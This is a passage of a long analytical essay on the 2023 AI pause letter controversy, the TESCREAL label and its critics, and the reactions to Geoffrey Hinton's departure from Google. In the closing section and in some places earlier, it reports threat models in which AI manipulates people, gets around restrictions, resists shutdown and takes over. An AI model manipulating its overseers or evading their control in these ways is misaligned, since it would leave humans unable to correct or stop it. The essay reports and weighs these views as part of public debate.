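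Other researchers concentrated on what the pause would not address. Gebru found it ironic that the institute wanted to stop anything stronger than GPT-4 but said so little about GPT-4 itself. She mentioned data theft and the badly paid African workers left with post-traumatic stress by the job. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* quoted her on the footnote: "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper?" According to Fortune (2023), two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argued that the institute had proposed nothing against existing harms such as careless misinformation, the unpaid use of artists' work and leaks of personal data. This is too strong, because the institute also proposed watermarks, audits and liability, which would all bear on such harms, although it put them well below the pause, in a single long sentence.

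### The reply of 31 March

That Friday, Reuters reported that four of the experts whose work the institute had cited were unhappy with the letter. Margaret Mitchell, by then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4. She also said that by treating questionable ideas as given, the letter promoted priorities and a story about AI that served the institute's supporters. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," which became one of the most repeated remarks of the episode.

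Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had a different complaint. The footnote cited a paper she had co-written on AI and existential risk, but that paper was about how the use of existing AI could affect decisions on climate change or nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. Her position does not fit the usual division between the two communities, because she worried about existential risks but traced them to present-day software. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and whose work the footnote also cited, stood by the letter and thought it sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

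Tegmark answered that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. This did not address Bender and Gebru's objection, which was to the sentence that cited them, though it is reasonable as a general rule about footnotes.

The same day, Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major published a joint reply through Gebru's institute, DAIR. They accepted a number of the letter's recommendations, and Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them saying that they had proposed some of these, such as watermarking, in 2021. They also agreed that it was "indeed time to act", and asked for more transparency and a public role in designing the technology.

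Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell rejected the pause letter's description of AI. They argued that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed its useful recommendations and directed attention to imaginary minds. They thought it dangerous to be distracted by visions of an AI utopia or apocalypse, and critics of AI safety repeated this claim many times in the following months. They wanted attention on AI companies, which they accused of exploitative practices, centralising power and increasing inequality.

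Their best argument is that people who hear that a program has a mind may start to hold the program responsible for what it does. "Accountability properly lies not with the artefacts but with their builders," the four wrote, in a line that BusinessWorld reprinted. That holds however capable the software becomes. It is also hard to see why the institute wrote about "digital minds" when Struckman and Kupiec quote its own website as saying that the danger comes "not from AI's potential malevolence or consciousness, but from its competence".

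This distinction also exposes a weakness in the reply, because if competence is the danger, a system without a mind can still be harmful. A program that finds security holes in a power grid is a threat whether or not it understands anything. The four authors also called human-competitive systems imaginary, a claim that was debatable in March 2023 and has since become much harder to defend.

### The institute's defence

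On 31 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute also published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI*. The institute said that its staff had written the letter after consulting Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. It added that Musk and the other signatories had first seen the letter when asked to sign.

The institute replied to the charge of hype by arguing that current systems already matched people at a wide variety of tasks, that the leading labs openly aimed for machines that could do almost everything as well as the best humans, and that no law of nature prevented this. It conceded that it might be wrong, but argued that even people who thought such machines were hype had reason to worry, since malicious users could misuse existing systems. It cited researchers who had shown in 2022 that a model for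 designing medicines could also design biochemical weapons.

The institute answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether it was unconcerned about present harms, and it named discrimination and bias, misinformation, the concentration of economic power, effects on labour, weapons and damage to the environment. It thanked the scholars who had exposed these harms and mentioned its support for the European Union's AI Act. Mitchell and Gebru would have had much less to complain about if the letter had included this list. The institute acknowledged bias only after others had complained, on a page that far fewer people were likely to read.

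The institute may have learned from this. In October 2023 it published another open letter with the youth organisation Encode Justice, this one on licensing AI and subtitled "On Addressing Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats".

### The Bender–Brakel exchange

Bender had begun her thread by calling the organisation behind the letter "a longtermist operation". She described longtermists as people who want to maximise the happiness of billions of future beings living in computer simulations.

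Mark Brakel, the institute's director of policy, replied to Bender on Twitter in three parts and denied that the institute was longtermist. Bender responded by challenging him to reveal who funded it and told him to stop publishing "alarmist open letters". The political scientist Josh Gellers recounted the exchange that same week in an essay on Medium, *Open Letter, Closed Minds* (Gellers, 2023).

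Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015. His foundation gave it about €3.5 million more in 2021, making it the largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development is getting blasted by the very researchers it cites*. Musk had also co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms in 2018, so people asked whether he wanted to slow down a competitor. Tegmark called the idea "quite hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter.

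Both Bender and Brakel had a case on longtermism. The institute's stated mission included reducing existential risk, and Vice said it hosted some of longtermism's biggest proponents. But the letter does not depend on the interests of people in the distant future. Its questions are about jobs, propaganda and control of "our civilization", and someone who cared only about people now alive could sign it without contradiction. Bender's description of longtermists caricatures even the strong version of the view, which does not require anyone to live in a simulation.

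Gellers, who said he was neither a longtermist nor an effective altruist and found the usual criticisms of both sensible, thought this whole line of attack was ad hominem. He was right about the pause, since a good proposal does not become bad because Musk has paid some of the people who wrote it. The objection is stronger against the rest of the letter. The institute asked governments to set up new regulators and fund technical safety research, and people close to it were well placed to advise the regulators and receive the funding. Mitchell's remark about priorities that benefit the institute's supporters can be read as a point about who gets to define the problem, in which case it matters who those supporters are.

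Bender remained critical of the institute. In May 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI, with Tegmark among the speakers. Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, to criticising the panel.

### Why people signed

In the spring of 2023 Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, wrote to 143 early signatories and asked why they had signed. Thirty-seven answered, and 21 of them agreed to an interview. They were mostly academics, with some company founders and engineers.

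Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

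They signed because they thought companies were releasing powerful software too fast and wanted someone to notice. Some hoped to influence developers. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious" when competition was pushing them to hurry. Others hoped to influence governments. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the market.

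Many of their worries were similar to those raised in FAccT papers, including misinformation, people growing attached to chatbots, voice-cloning fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Winfield was angry that Kenyan content moderators had to look at traumatising material for low pay and without psychological support, and he thought it absurd to build ever more complex AI during a climate emergency. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want the whole world using an assistant shaped by a young, privileged white man at a top university. A few feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should build more powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

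With 37 volunteers out of tens of thousands of signatories, the study cannot show what the typical signatory believed. People who had signed with reservations may also have been more eager to explain themselves. But the study does show that a signature was poor evidence of belief in an AI apocalypse or in longtermism. Critics had good reason to judge the letter by its text, but not to infer the signatories' philosophy from their names. The interviews are also awkward for the institute, because some of its supporters cared about content moderators in Nairobi, whom the letter did not mention.

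### Objections to the pause itself

The most direct attacks on the six-month pause came largely from people outside AI ethics, who doubted that it could work. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, thought it made no sense because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", as Fortune (2023) reported. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it a collective action problem and thought the organisers had meant to start a conversation. Some AI safety advocates also had doubts, because a pause might only let rivals catch up with OpenAI, which they thought at least took the risk of catastrophe seriously, and because nobody knew of a protocol that could prove a powerful model safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

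On China, the institute answered that six months would be too short for anyone to catch up. But the letter asked for *at least* six months, and the institute admitted that governance work would "undoubtedly take longer". It never explained what would happen to the pausing countries' lead if the halt lasted years.

The institute gave a better answer to Mitchell's question about what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It said most researchers accepted the amount of computation used in training as a good measure of a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. This is workable in principle, but the institute did not name a threshold, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4.

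Narayanan accepted that loss of control was a valid long-term concern, but feared that exaggerated talk of powerful AI would persuade companies to lock down their models, making it harder for outside researchers to find security flaws. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, thought the proposed pause was vague and ineffective. She preferred rules on disclosing training data and on where companies may use language models. These are serious criticisms of the pause as policy, and they don't depend on hostility to longtermists.

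No lab paused. Six months later Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop them, and blamed a "race to the bottom" between companies. In September 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. That statement has about 134,000 signatures.

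### Who deserved the credit

Gellers argued that ethics researchers attacked a letter that shared so many of their aims because "they want the credit". He thought that Bender and her colleagues resented seeing "tech bros" rewarded for pushing policy in a direction that scholars had urged for years. His essay is not neutral, since he imagines the ethicists musing about the ignorant masses from expensive recliners, but his claim has some basis. "We wrote a whole paper in late 2020," Bender reminded her followers, and the joint reply also pointed out that its authors had made some of the recommendations first.

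They had grounds for wanting this on the record, and for any resentment they felt. Gebru and Mitchell had lost their jobs at Google in the dispute that began with "Stochastic Parrots". Two years later, a letter signed by Musk made headlines with a similar warning about the race to build larger models, and it cited their paper in a footnote to a sentence they considered false.

Still, a wish for credit cannot explain most of what they wrote. When Bender told policymakers whom to listen to instead, she recommended five scholars and two journalists, but not herself. More credit would not have settled the matter either, since the institute had cited the paper prominently and the authors wanted nothing to do with it. They objected mainly to the institute's picture of AI as a powerful agent that might get out of hand, because they saw AI as a product that companies had chosen to build and sell.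 The two views lead to different priorities even when the list of regulations is much the same.

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the episode as a sign of a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people concerned with existing harms and those concerned with future ones. That description fits the quarrel over longtermism and funding well, but not the dispute about the footnote. Bender and her co-authors had been cited for a claim they had argued against, and they would have had the same reason to object whatever the philosophy of the people citing them.

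## TESCREAL: how the word was made, spread and disputed

On 13 March 2023, nine days before the date on the pause letter, Émile Torres posted a Twitter thread explaining a new word, TESCREAL (pronounced "tess-cree-all"). Torres had already attacked longtermism in Aeon, and Timnit Gebru had attacked effective altruism in Wired. TESCREAL refers to a bundle of seven ideologies that includes these two. Torres and Gebru argue that the bundle explains why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do almost any intellectual task, and why some of the people closest to that project warn that AGI could kill everyone.

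### The seven letters

Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, listed the seven in roughly the order in which they appeared:

- **Transhumanism**: the belief that people should use technology to remake themselves, for instance to live indefinitely or gain new senses.
- **Extropianism**: the first organised transhumanist movement, active from the late 1980s, which prized "perpetual progress" and self-transformation.
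- **Singularitarianism**: the expectation of a "Singularity", when machines that improve themselves make technology change faster than anyone can follow.
- **Cosmism**: in its modern form, the hope that humans will merge with machines and spread through the universe.
- **Rationalism**: the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong, whose members try to make better decisions and hold truer beliefs.
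- **Effective altruism**: the movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good.
- **Longtermism**: the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top. They share a vision of a posthuman civilisation among the stars, with trillions of inhabitants, many of them digital. In this vision, a superintelligent machine would be the quickest way to create that civilisation, but a badly made one would prevent it from ever existing.

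The writer Ozy Brennan is the term's most thorough critic. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes rationalism and effective altruism as communities and most of the term's other components as beliefs. The distinction matters because people can join a community, go to its meetings and give to its charities without accepting any particular view of the far future.

### A shorthand for an unreadable draft

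Gebru started the collaboration in late 2022. She wanted to write about how eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who has children, had influenced AGI. The draft kept stalling because the people in it needed long introductions. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public talk in 2023, Torres gave Nick Bostrom as the prime example. He is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects the Singularity, knows the leading modern cosmist, has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. Repeating such a list for each person made the paper unmanageable, so Torres proposed an acronym.

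In the same talk, Gebru said that she had long noticed eugenic undertones in AI research but was surprised by how direct the link was. She had been reading Ben Goertzel, the cosmist who popularised the term AGI and wanted to create beings that were no longer human.

### The Bostrom email

In 2022 Torres had also come across an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old student at the London School of Economics. The email was about how to talk to outsiders. Bostrom wrote that Black people were "more stupid than whites", said he liked the sentence and thought it true, and then used a racial slur. He denied disliking Black people or wanting anyone to treat them badly. He thought many people on the list would appreciate such bluntness, but that it would work less well elsewhere.

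Torres asked Anders Sandberg, a long-time collaborator of Bostrom's, whether the email was genuine. Sandberg apparently warned Bostrom, who published an apology in January 2023 before Torres could publish anything. Bostrom repudiated the email and called the slur repulsive. He said that whether genes play any part in differences between groups was outside his field, and that he would leave the debate to people who knew more. Sandberg posted the apology on Twitter and added that the email had become "significantly more offensive in the current cultural context". People who had been students in the 1990s replied that it would have been just as offensive then. Gebru wrote that she could not decide whether the email, the apology or Sandberg's thread was worst, then settled on the apology and the thread because both men had had time to prepare them.

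Gebru had already been saying on Twitter that longtermism was "rooted in eugenics". The email showed a founder of the movement making a racist claim on the mailing list of one of the seven ideologies. His remark about what the list would appreciate is also evidence about the other members, or at least about how he saw them.

But Torres wrote in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (January 2023) that the email had only a background role in the original plan for the article, and that a single statement should not define anyone's career. The case depends more on what Bostrom wrote later. His 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic pressures" among the dangers, by which he meant that less intellectually talented people might have more children and gradually make the species "less brainy but more fertile". In 2017 he and Sandberg repeated the claim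 that IQ and fertility are negatively correlated, and one of the studies they cited compared the test scores of Black and white Americans.

Bostrom, however, wrote in an essay on transhumanist values that racism is unacceptable. He was also the main author of a transhumanist FAQ that condemned the coercion and racial assumptions of the old eugenics programmes. In the 2002 paper, he went on to say that such selection would be too slow to matter before other developments overtook it. Torres finds it hard to avoid the conclusion that Bostrom still believes what he wrote in 1996. That goes beyond the evidence, since Bostrom had repudiated the email, and someone can decline to discuss genetics without holding the old view. He did leave open whether genes contribute to differences between groups, and many of his critics objected to that.

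### From a thread to the newspapers

In a thread in March, Torres gave four reasons for treating the ideologies as a bundle: they descended from eugenics, shared many members, had linked worldviews, and had influenced the people building AI. Gebru took up the word and used it often on Twitter, where listing all seven names would have filled much of a post.

By mid-June the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat had all used the word or looked into it, according to Truthdig, and The Washington Spectator had run a guide to the "weird ideologies" by Dave Troy. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had put it in his Twitter profile, which for a time read "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList" and also listed "AI accelerationist". He later deleted "TESCREAList", and Torres supposes he had realised it was not a compliment. Some other Twitter users also tried to reclaim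 the word, as "LGBTESCREAL".

In their talk that year, Gebru and Torres wondered whether they would have to add e/acc, the accelerationists' abbreviation, to TESCREAL, making the word even clunkier.

The paper did not appear until April 2024, in the journal First Monday, so for more than a year people could pick up the label without being able to read the full argument for it. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh wrote one of the first critiques, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, and Torres has complained that they based it on a handful of social media posts. The complaint is fair, but Gebru and Torres had chosen to use the word in public before publishing the paper, and the posts were most of what a critic could read then.

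### The thread and the paper compared

Anuja Jaiswal, a human rights consultant, summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), lists four shared properties, which differ slightly from the four in the thread. Gebru and Torres merged descent from eugenics and shared membership into one property, covering historical roots and present-day communities. They made the linked worldviews more specific by pointing to a shared eschatology, a doctrine about the ultimate fate of humanity, in which AGI brings either utopia or doom. They kept influence as a property and added a list of billionaires. They made discriminatory attitudes a separate property, citing statements from leading figures, the interest in IQ, and sympathy for Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and intelligence.

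This last change makes the argument harder to dismiss, because bad origins are a weak criticism unless the bad part has survived. It also makes the paper more accusatory. DAIR, Gebru's institute, argues on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the framework behind AGI grew out of Anglo-American eugenics, and that the same prejudices therefore remain widespread in the movement to build it. According to the page, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their makers use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

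Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers can test a system built for a stated purpose, such as a bridge or a translation program, against that purpose. Nobody can write such a test for a machine meant to do everything, so, in the words of the abstract reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build well-defined systems.

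The paper's engineering argument is close to what many AI safety advocates have said, from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to the pause letter. A safety researcher could accept it and still reject everything in the paper about eugenics.

### Shared people and money

The historical part of the case is strong. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, had earlier written a defence of transhumanism with Bostrom. Yudkowsky was active among the Extropians before he founded the rationalist community, and he started the Singularity Summit with the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a later essay by Torres, credits the summit with helping DeepMind, now Google's main AI lab, get its first money from Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in DeepMind,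 co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy".

So any explanation of how DeepMind and OpenAI began has to include these circles. Torres goes further, claiming that a full explanation of the race to build superintelligence has to mention all seven ideologies, and challenges "TESCREAL deniers" such as the philosopher Seth Lazar to give one without them. The case for this claim is weaker. Torres includes effective altruism mainly because longtermism grew out of it, and Extropianism is by Torres's own account mostly defunct. Torres also accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit. The beliefs of a few founders may explain why anyone tried to build AGI when it looked like a fantasy, but once ChatGPT had shown that there was a market, a company could join the race without any beliefs about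 humanity's future in space.

The funding is real too, but the funders did not all have the same aims. Jaiswal writes that Gebru and Torres list eight current or former billionaires who together put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL bundle. They include both Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is a major funder of AI safety, and Andreessen, who opposes most limits on AI.

### How much the groups agree

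Brennan accepts that the concept gets something right. Yudkowsky thinks that AGI built with present knowledge would wipe out humanity, while Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cause deaths. But both assume that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who agree on far more than they notice. A medieval peasant would need an explanation of liberal democracy to understand the quarrel between the two parties.

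Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone taking part. Effective altruists often worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, similarly objected that he had never met a cosmist. An old link does exist, since Yudkowsky once hired Goertzel to work at his institute.

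Torres replies that nobody claimed the groups were identical, and compares them to places on a wall map of ideologies. The seven are distinct up close but seem to merge from across the room, while Gebru's and Torres's own views are more than five feet away from them on the map. Torres applies this to Yudkowsky and Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist, who both hope that posthuman beings will one day fill the galaxy. For Torres, the only significant difference is that Yudkowsky wants those beings to share human values, and so wants to wait until someone knows how to ensure that they will.

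That difference is large for anyone alive now. Yudkowsky wants to stop the research because he expects it to kill everyone, while Verdon, as Torres describes him, wants to continue it and would not mind if machines replaced humanity. Whether this counts as a small variation depends on how broadly one compares the two positions, and Torres gives no reason to prefer the broader comparison.

It is also unclear who counts as a TESCREAList, because the definition has changed. In a June 2023 article, Torres first defined a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies. In the later essay, Torres requires a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that people ought to create a posthuman species, but notes that Gebru may see this differently. A doctor who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities as an effective altruist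 and reads LessWrong, but has no interest in becoming digital, would be a TESCREAList only under the second of these three definitions.

The narrowest definition is the most defensible, and Torres uses it to exclude some effective altruists. But the claims about how many people fit it are then harder to support. Torres writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. One reader replied with a guess of 5 to 10 percent of adults there and below 20 percent of technology workers, though neither offered a survey.

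### Eugenics and the argument from origins

Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Its supporters tried to change populations over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. In the United States this included forced sterilisation. The second wave followed advances in genetic engineering, which seemed to offer improvement within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two, because its early advocates included the biologist Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

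Philosophers already use the term "liberal eugenics" for enhancement that people choose for themselves or their children, so Torres's use of "eugenics" for transhumanism is not simply an insult. However, most readers associate the word with sterilisation and racial laws, and the main objection to those is that they were coercive. Torres argues that a liberal programme would also become coercive in practice. This prediction is possible, but it needs more support than Julian Huxley's biography.

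An idea's origins do not settle whether it is true. Galton also developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers at FAccT use to detect discrimination. The history is only a reason to check whether the old prejudices survived, and Torres has some evidence besides the email. For example, Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu took figures linking IQ to poverty and crime from *The Bell Curve*, which Murray co-wrote. Examples like this show that some influential writers were comfortable with disreputable work. They do not show how common the attitude was, and they have little to do with the main technical worry of AI safety, since someone who considers IQ tests worthless can still fear a machine that resists being switched off.

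Hughes and Sennesh object to the history itself. They share some of the criticism of Silicon Valley's elites, but argue that each of these philosophies also has a progressive wing, which Gebru and Torres ignore, and that tying them all to a toxic elite is a conspiracy theory. Torres calls this "risible". Torres is right about the conspiracy charge, since the shared offices, donations and co-written papers are public and the argument requires no secret plan. The point about progressive wings is stronger, because in the later essay Torres puts a *libertarian* version of transhumanism at the core of the bundle, which leaves room for other versions to which the criticism does not apply.

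### Philosophy, facts and rival utopias

Torres's most serious fear is still the one from the Aeon essay, that people who expect a paradise will justify almost anything to reach it. The evidence includes Bostrom's calculation that a minuscule reduction in existential risk could outweigh a vast number of present lives, and Yudkowsky's argument that it is better to torture one person for fifty years than for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a speck in the eye. Brennan answers that moral philosophers often invent repugnant cases to test their principles, and that longtermist philosophers mostly treat the arguments about tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve. Brennan thinks Torres has found little sign that anyone acts on them, but concedes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their philosophy, and that the danger comes from this. They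 speak of "getting off the crazy train" before an argument leads somewhere monstrous, but find it hard to say what principle they use to decide when to get off.

Brennan thinks the dispute over priorities is about facts, above all whether AI might cause extinction within decades, and hardly about philosophy. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand. By longtermist reasoning, that risk would justify considering a temporary ban on aeroplanes, but longtermists think other threats are larger, so they do not campaign for one.

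This does not fit with Brennan's later claim that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. Brennan makes that claim in a long attack on Torres's ideas, which include slowing or halting technological innovation and ending economic growth, and asks what would then happen to premature babies who depend on machines. That is a good question for Torres, but Gebru is a computer scientist who wants people to build narrower tools, and her case against AGI does not require giving up incubators.

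### A term of abuse

Many of the people Torres calls TESCREALists regard the word as a slur. Torres concedes in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* that this "isn't entirely inaccurate", because its two authors introduced it for people they consider racist, sexist and dangerous. In *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Midlane (2025) asked Torres why they had started a podcast on the subject. Torres answered, "To destroy the TESCREAL movement!", and then called that a bit too grandiose.

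"TESCREAL" is a hostile word, but it can still be accurate. It is a term of intellectual history for the movements someone has passed through, and also an accusation that the person shares the worst views found in any of them. Someone can tweet the word without deciding which meaning they intend, and a reader cannot tell from the tweet.

Commenters on Torres's essay asked why it didn't just use "posthumanist" or "transhumanist". Torres replied that "posthumanist" already means something else in the humanities. The case against "transhumanist" is weaker. If a TESCREAList is anyone who wants to create posthumans, the older word covers nearly the same people, and many of them use it for themselves. But it doesn't carry the acronym's accusation or show the ideologies' shared history, which Torres considers the point of the acronym.

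### What the label says about regulation

Suppose a parliament is considering a ban on training AI systems above a certain size, and a newspaper calls one of the expert witnesses a TESCREAList.

The newspaper's description of the witness as TESCREAL does not tell readers which way the witness will argue on the ban, because Truthdig places the positions of Andreessen, Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute all inside the TESCREAL community. Andreessen would oppose the ban. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes his claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing such life-saving AI is a form of murder. Yudkowsky would support the ban but probably find it too weak, since he has argued for an international treaty backed by military strikes on data centres. A witness from the Future of Life Institute might ask for a six-month pause.

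They can still infer something about the witness's reasons from the label. He probably believes that machines could outthink people and that the consequences would be enormous, so he is unlikely to call the ban pointless on the grounds that AGI is a fantasy. The label may also help with the question of how long a ban should last. Yudkowsky wants to build superintelligence eventually, once someone has worked out how to align it with human values. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium that might be permanent. Torres and Yudkowsky would therefore both vote for the ban and Andreessen against it, although Torres places Yudkowsky close to Andreessen.

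Even the reasons attributed to a person need checking. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* describes Andreessen's position as a longtermist obligation, but the deaths he lists are from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Someone who didn't care about the far future could make the same argument. The label also doesn't show whether a witness would support audits for bias or liability for faulty products.

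### The word in later research

Some scholars now use TESCREAL as a description rather than an accusation. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) mentions it in a footnote as Torres and Gebru's name for a convergence of ideologies. Bristow and colleagues had suggested a more careful use in December 2023, separating the broad concept of AI safety, which most people can accept, from particular conceptions of it. In their view, the TESCREAL criticism applies to one conception, which takes a definite stance on AGI's place in human history, and people who reject that conception could develop a better one. This keeps what is useful in the criticism without condemning everyone who works on safety.

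*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) draws the boundaries differently. It analyses the language of AI executives and centres the doctrine on the belief that technology is the superior way to solve any social problem. Longtermism can reinforce this doctrine by making AGI seem necessary for humanity's future, or motivate criticism of it on grounds of existential risk. This accounts for the split between Yudkowsky and Andreessen better than a single bundle does. Hughes and Sennesh were still disputing the acronym in July 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

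The most ambitious use so far came in November 2026. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) adopt Gebru and Torres's idea that AI safety has roots in eugenics, and argue that the field's neglect of racism against Black people is therefore no accident. They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total and overtook ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

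The method partly explains this result. Silva and Oduro assigned each paper to exactly one field, and their definition of AI ethics included research on discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would normally count as ethics. A division of labour between the two fields could also produce such figures without any influence from eugenics. Testing whether that influence explains them would require comparing safety researchers who came through the TESCREAL movements with those who did not. The problem affects the study's vocabulary count less, because that count covers every field. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm as a safety issue.

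## May 2023: Hinton, the extinction statement and the charge of marketing

On 1 May 2023, a month after the quarrel over the pause letter, The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and was warning about the technology he had helped to invent. Hinton, then 75, had worked at Google for a decade and shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for research on neural networks. Later that month he signed a one-sentence statement on extinction, alongside the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some critics replied that people who build AI are advertising it when they say it might kill everyone.

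### Hinton's remark about Gebru

Hinton thought the Times had implied that he left Google in order to criticise it, and he corrected this on Twitter. Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reprints the tweet, in which he said that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had "acted very responsibly". Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had reason to disagree, because Google had forced them out of its Ethical AI team.

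The next day, Hinton told Jake Tapper what frightened him (CNN, 2023). He said there are few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. A machine much cleverer than people would be good at manipulating them, he said, because it would have learned how from them. It could also program, so it would find ways around any restrictions, and he had no solution to offer.

Tapper then brought up Gebru, whom he took for a man until Hinton corrected him. Tapper asked whether Hinton wished he had supported the whistleblowers more. Hinton replied that their concerns were rather different from his and "aren't as existentially serious as the idea of these things" outsmarting people and taking over. He also said that it was easier to speak up after leaving.

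If "existential" is meant in Bostrom's sense, the comparison is hard to dispute, since a biased language model can ruin lives without threatening the species. But Tapper had asked about support for colleagues, and the scale of Gebru's concerns had no bearing on whether Google treated her fairly. The remark about leaving first was also odd, because she had spoken up while still working there and lost her job for it.

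Mitchell told the Associated Press, in a story Fortune (2023) carried on 3 May, that she was upset Hinton had not spoken out while he was in a position of power, especially after Gebru's dismissal. She called it "a privilege that he gets to jump" past discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography to worry about something further off.

The longest reply came from Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. She had organised Google employees against a contract to build image recognition for military drones, and says the company pushed her out in 2019, though Google says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's round of interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" and said she had not seen him at any of the rallies. She argued that warnings only work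 if people can give them safely, so colleagues who keep quiet while a company punishes one critic help to silence the next. Hinton did not respond to the magazine, and what he told Tapper does not answer her argument.

Whittaker took Hinton's remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me." She said the harms already happening fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and people in insecure work, and she found it stunning that anyone could deny they were existential. She was using "existential" in the broader sense common in AI ethics, so she and Hinton partly meant different things by it. She also suggested that a rich man with AI investments was afraid of no longer being among the most powerful, though nobody can verify that motive.

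On the danger itself, she saw no evidence that language models had a "spark of consciousness", and pointed out that people could still unplug the servers. Hinton's argument doesn't require consciousness. The unplugging point is more relevant, but he argued at a conference that week that even if such machines cannot pull levers directly, "they can certainly get us to pull levers."

Hinton and Whittaker disagreed most deeply about companies. Hinton told Tapper that technology companies were the most likely to see how to keep AI under control. Whittaker's main worry was the handful of corporations that decide what to build and for whom.

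In *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, Thalen reported on Twitter users who contrasted the praise for Hinton with the harassment that women at Google had faced for raising the alarm years earlier. The contrast is fair as a complaint about whom the press listens to, but Gebru's earlier warning was different from Hinton's.

### One sentence and its signatories

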